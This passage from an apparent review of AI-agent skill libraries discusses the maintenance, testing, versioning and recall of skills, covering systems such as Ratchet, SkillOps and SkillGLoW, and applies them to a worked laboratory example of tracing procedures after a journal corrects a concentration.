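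Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ratchet*, tested a remedy for this problem, which they call library drift. A companion paper by the same team, *Library Drift*, describes it as growth without management based on results, which makes searches worse and leads agents to use unsuitable skills. The team gave Claude Opus 4.7 a set of 100 programming tasks, each of which the model had failed at least once in five attempts. Sixty were for practice and 40 for testing. In each of 100 rounds, the model attempted the tasks, sorted its practice failures by type and could write a skill when at least three failures followed the same pattern. The library had three main rules:

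- **Retirement by outcome.** After at least 100 uses, the system retires a skill if (successes − failures) / uses is −0.10 or lower.
- **A cap.** At most 50 skills can be active, and the one with the lowest score makes room for a new one.
- **Writing guidance.** A fixed page tells the model what each part of a skill should contain, such as mistakes seen in earlier runs and a check to make before finishing.

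The pass rate on the test tasks, averaged over three repetitions, rose from 0.258 in the first round to 0.584 over the last ten rounds. The table shows how the gain changed when the team altered one part at a time.

| Version | Change from first ten to last ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Full system | +0.328 |
| Agent uses no skills | +0.002 |
| Agent always uses the closest match | +0.077 |
| No writing guidance | +0.187 |
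| Faster, stricter retirement | −0.019 |
| Cap of 100 instead of 50 | +0.317 |
| No grouping of similar failure labels | +0.374 |
| No check for an existing skill on the topic | +0.363 |

The writing guidance clearly mattered, and so did letting the model decide whether a skill fitted the task. The two measures against duplicates were unnecessary, perhaps because the guidance already made the skills consistent enough. Doubling the cap made no clear difference.

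Zhang and colleagues also call retirement necessary, but they never ran the system without it. They only made it stricter, by judging skills after 20 uses and retiring any with a score of zero or lower. This shows that careless retirement can wipe out the benefit of a library, but not how much careful retirement adds. The control without skills can't show this either, because a badly kept library can't affect an agent that uses no skills.

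The retirement score also doesn't account for task difficulty. A score of −0.10 always corresponds to a success rate of 45%. A skill that doubled the success rate on very hard tasks from 20% to 40% would score −0.20, so the system would retire it, but it would keep a skill that made no difference on easy tasks. Comparing each skill with runs of the same tasks without it would be fairer, but would require more runs.

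The team also proves that, under certain assumptions, the cap and the retirement rule limit how far the pass rate can fall below the rate without skills. With their settings, the limit is a drop of 0.35, which is more than the starting rate of 0.258, so the proof guarantees nothing in this experiment.

### SkillOps

SkillOps, Song and colleagues' system that gives every skill a contract, maintains a library before any agent uses it. It looks for duplicates, rarely useful skills, frequent failures, missing checks and skills that don't fit together. It then applies one of five actions, shown here with invented examples.

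| Action | When SkillOps uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | Two skills do the same job | Combine change_medium and refresh_medium |
| Repair | A skill often fails or has missing parts | Restore a lost script from a near-identical skill |
| Retire | A skill is rarely useful and has a duplicate | Remove the less useful of two table-cleaning skills |
| Add a validator | Nothing checks the skill's output | Count the rows after csv-deduplication |
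| Add an adapter | One skill's output doesn't suit the next skill's input | Convert a spreadsheet to CSV before csv-deduplication |

Fixed rules make nearly all of these decisions, so a full pass over 2,000 skills costs less than a cent. The team's May 2026 results with GPT-4o mini come from testing seven agents on simulated household tasks, with a library of 200 skills.

| How the agent finds skills | Success without upkeep | Success with SkillOps |
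|---|---|---|
| Keyword and similarity search together | 38.2% | 41.1% |
| SkillWeaver, which repairs skills as it works | 41.3% | 43.8% |
| Similarity search | 32.3% | 33.4% |
| Keyword search | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| Graph of dependencies | 42.8% | 43.6% |
| A language model ranks the skills | 49.8% | 50.3% |
| ReAct, with the whole library in its input | 11.9% | 11.9% |

The gains are small. Each figure comes from 555 task runs, so the largest gain is about 16 extra successes and the gain for the language-model ranking is about three. Song and colleagues conclude that search-based agents benefit most and that upkeep may conflict with agents that repair their own skills. The table only partly supports this, since SkillWeaver had the second-largest gain. The conflict appeared mainly in SkillWeaver's token use, which rose slightly at some library sizes.

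Upkeep mattered more to SkillOps's own planner, whose success rate fell from 79.5% to 71.9% without upkeep. The experiment is a weak guide to real libraries because the skills came from SkillsBench, which covers very different work from household chores. The larger libraries also contained many artificially damaged copies, with the kinds of damage SkillOps is built to detect.

### Testing a change before committing it

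A merged or rewritten skill can read well and still work less well than the skills it replaces. Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGLoW*, address this by testing every change to the library on real tasks. Their system groups tasks that share a method of solution and condenses what the agent learned from each group into one general skill. At the end of a round, the agent attempts the tasks with the new set of skills. The system commits the new set only if

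V ≥ A − 0.02

where V is the new set's average score and A is the score to match. A is at least as high as the score of the current library and the score without any skills. If the current library scores 0.60 and the agent scores 0.45 without skills, the new set needs at least 0.58. Otherwise the current library stays in place.

Across 12 runs with three models and four benchmarks, the system made 26 such decisions, accepting 19 changes and rejecting seven. A score that takes less computation, calculated while condensing the skills, would have accepted four of those seven. In one case, that score implied that the agent would solve about 15 of 53 mathematics problems with the new skills, but it solved only eight.

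By the final round, the library that had passed these checks raised the success rate by an average of 14.7 points over using no skills. The new sets from that round, counted whether or not they had passed, raised it by 9.6 points. Part of this difference would appear even if the check only selected lucky results, because when the system rejects a new set, the comparison keeps the old library's higher earlier score, which may be partly luck. Results on new tasks avoid this problem. On 60 household tasks that the system had not used to build or check its skills, the average success rate rose from 73.9% to 83.9%. This is good evidence that the finished library helps, but it doesn't show how much the check contributed.

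The system also makes one decision for the whole library, so it can accept a bad change when several good ones outweigh it. One of its general skills, which covered eight loosely related tasks, fixed one of them and broke another. Testing each changed skill separately would catch more of these cases but require more runs.

### Upkeep and the number of skills

The April 2026 version of Li's survey concluded that "admission and repair matter more than raw skill count". It graded the evidence for admission checks A, the top grade, which requires several controlled experiments or one clean experiment with independent support. It graded the evidence for maintenance A/B, where B means a single controlled study or a strong measurement. The July version, which covers 30 more papers, lowered admission checks to A/B and maintenance to B. Its summary says only that admission and repair are "repeatedly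 important", and this weaker claim is probably the better reading of the evidence.

The most direct comparison in the survey comes from AutoRefine, a system that regularly merges and removes skills. In a travel-planning test, switching off this maintenance made the library 4.5 times as large, while the share of skills in use fell from 71% to 8% and the pass rate fell from 35.6% to 31.1%.

Li also notes that upkeep may not be worth the effort in a library that serves only a handful of tasks, and that strict admission checks can exclude skills that matter only for rare tasks. Retirement rules designed for software suit laboratories poorly. A protocol that a laboratory runs twice a month would take more than four years to reach Ratchet's minimum of 100 uses, and a procedure for cleaning up a chemical spill is valuable even if nobody ever needs it.

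### What to record about each procedure

Ordinary version control records who changed a text and when, but Li points out that it doesn't record which run or check justified the change. A library needs that information to decide what to do when the evidence changes. Here is an invented record for the medium change:

```
name:            change_medium
version:         4 (replaces 3)     status: active
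interval:        every other day    source: article A, culture section
amount:          1 ml of 2 ml       source: laboratory SOP 12
written by:      protocol agent, with model name and date
checks passed:   rule engine, simulation, dye run (results attached)
approved by:     head of cell culture, 5 November 2026
permitted uses:  mouse stem cells in 2 ml dishes; pump and incubator only
uses:            prepare_medium 3
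used by:         thirty_day_culture 2
```

Sources are listed for individual values because one procedure often combines several documents. Any edit cancels the checks and approval until someone repeats them. The last two lines show what may break if this procedure is changed or removed. Removing change_medium, for example, would leave thirty_day_culture with a step it can't perform.

Some of these fields are already common. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 research skills. All have a version number and 159 have a named author, but only 100 list the capabilities they need, such as reading files or running commands. *SkillWiki* (2026) goes further by linking skills to their sources, tools, validation records and earlier versions. Its agents can propose, review and release changes on their own, but users can overrule them.

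The library should also keep old versions without running them. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) does this by loading only the highest-numbered version of each skill and logging every decision about it. Restoring version 3 after a bad version 4 then means saving it again as version 5, which usefully leaves the mistake visible in the history.

Systems differ in how quickly they undo changes to the library. Ratchet restores its best earlier library only after the pass rate has stayed more than 0.10 below its best for five consecutive rounds. PSN, another system in Li's survey, reverses a change if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%, so one extra failure triggers a reversal. Waiting longer avoids overreacting to chance failures, but it also allows more failures to occur. That may be acceptable for a programming exercise, but a laboratory growing irreplaceable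 cells should probably suspend a procedure after one unexplained failure and investigate before deciding whether to restore an older version.

### Recalling procedures after a correction

Suppose a journal corrects article A, which gave the concentration of one ingredient in the stem-cell medium as 10 µM instead of 1 µM. A scheduled search for corrections to cited sources finds the notice. The laboratory then has to find every procedure that the error could have affected, including those that don't cite the article.

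The search starts with the procedures that cite the corrected passage. It then adds every procedure that uses one of these or that an agent adapted from one of these, and repeats this step with the added procedures until no new ones appear. In this invented library, the search gives the following result.

| Procedure | Connection to the error | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| prepare_medium 3 | Cites the corrected passage | Suspends it, corrects the value and tests it as version 4 |
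| change_medium 4 | Uses prepare_medium 3 | Suspends it, then retests it with the corrected medium |
| thirty_day_culture 2 | Uses change_medium 4 | Suspends it until change_medium passes |
| prepare_small_batch 1 | An agent adapted it from prepare_medium 2 | Suspends it, corrects the value and retests it |
| prepare_large_batch 2 | Cites the corrected passage; version 1 used the supplier's value, 1 µM | Restores version 1 as version 3 after a retest |
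| count_cells 2 | Cites another part of the article | Keeps it active once a scientist confirms that the correction doesn't affect it |

Restoring an earlier version undoes a bad edit but doesn't remove an error that was in the source from the beginning. It works for prepare_large_batch because its first version had a different source. It would not help with prepare_medium, whose version 2 has the same wrong concentration.

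The laboratory shouldn't stop following the links just because a procedure is several steps away from the error. SkillOps has a formula for passing risk from one skill to the skills that depend on it:

new risk = (1 − α) × own risk + α × highest risk among the skills it uses

If α = 0.5 and a faulty prepare_medium has a risk of 1, an otherwise sound change_medium gets 0.5 and thirty_day_culture gets 0.25. These scores can help decide which skills need extra checks, but the cells get the same wrong medium however many procedures lie in between, so a recall has to include all three procedures.

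The tests need checking too. If an agent copied a test's expected concentration from article A, the corrected procedure will fail that test and the faulty one will pass. A dye run measures volumes, so it won't reveal the difference, and at least one retest has to use real cells.

Suspending a procedure stops new runs, but some dishes may be halfway through a thirty-day run. Cancelling their medium changes could kill the cells, so a scientist has to decide whether to move the cells to the corrected medium or end the experiment. The run log should show which dishes, frozen samples and results came from the faulty version.

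Some copies of the error will have no link to article A. An agent may have recalled 10 µM from its model's training, or taken it from a second article that repeated the first. The laboratory should also search the library for the ingredient's name and check every concentration it finds. Until the corrected versions pass, the system should keep the old value out of search results. It should also leave a note explaining why, because an agent that finds no procedure for the medium may read the uncorrected article and repeat the mistake.
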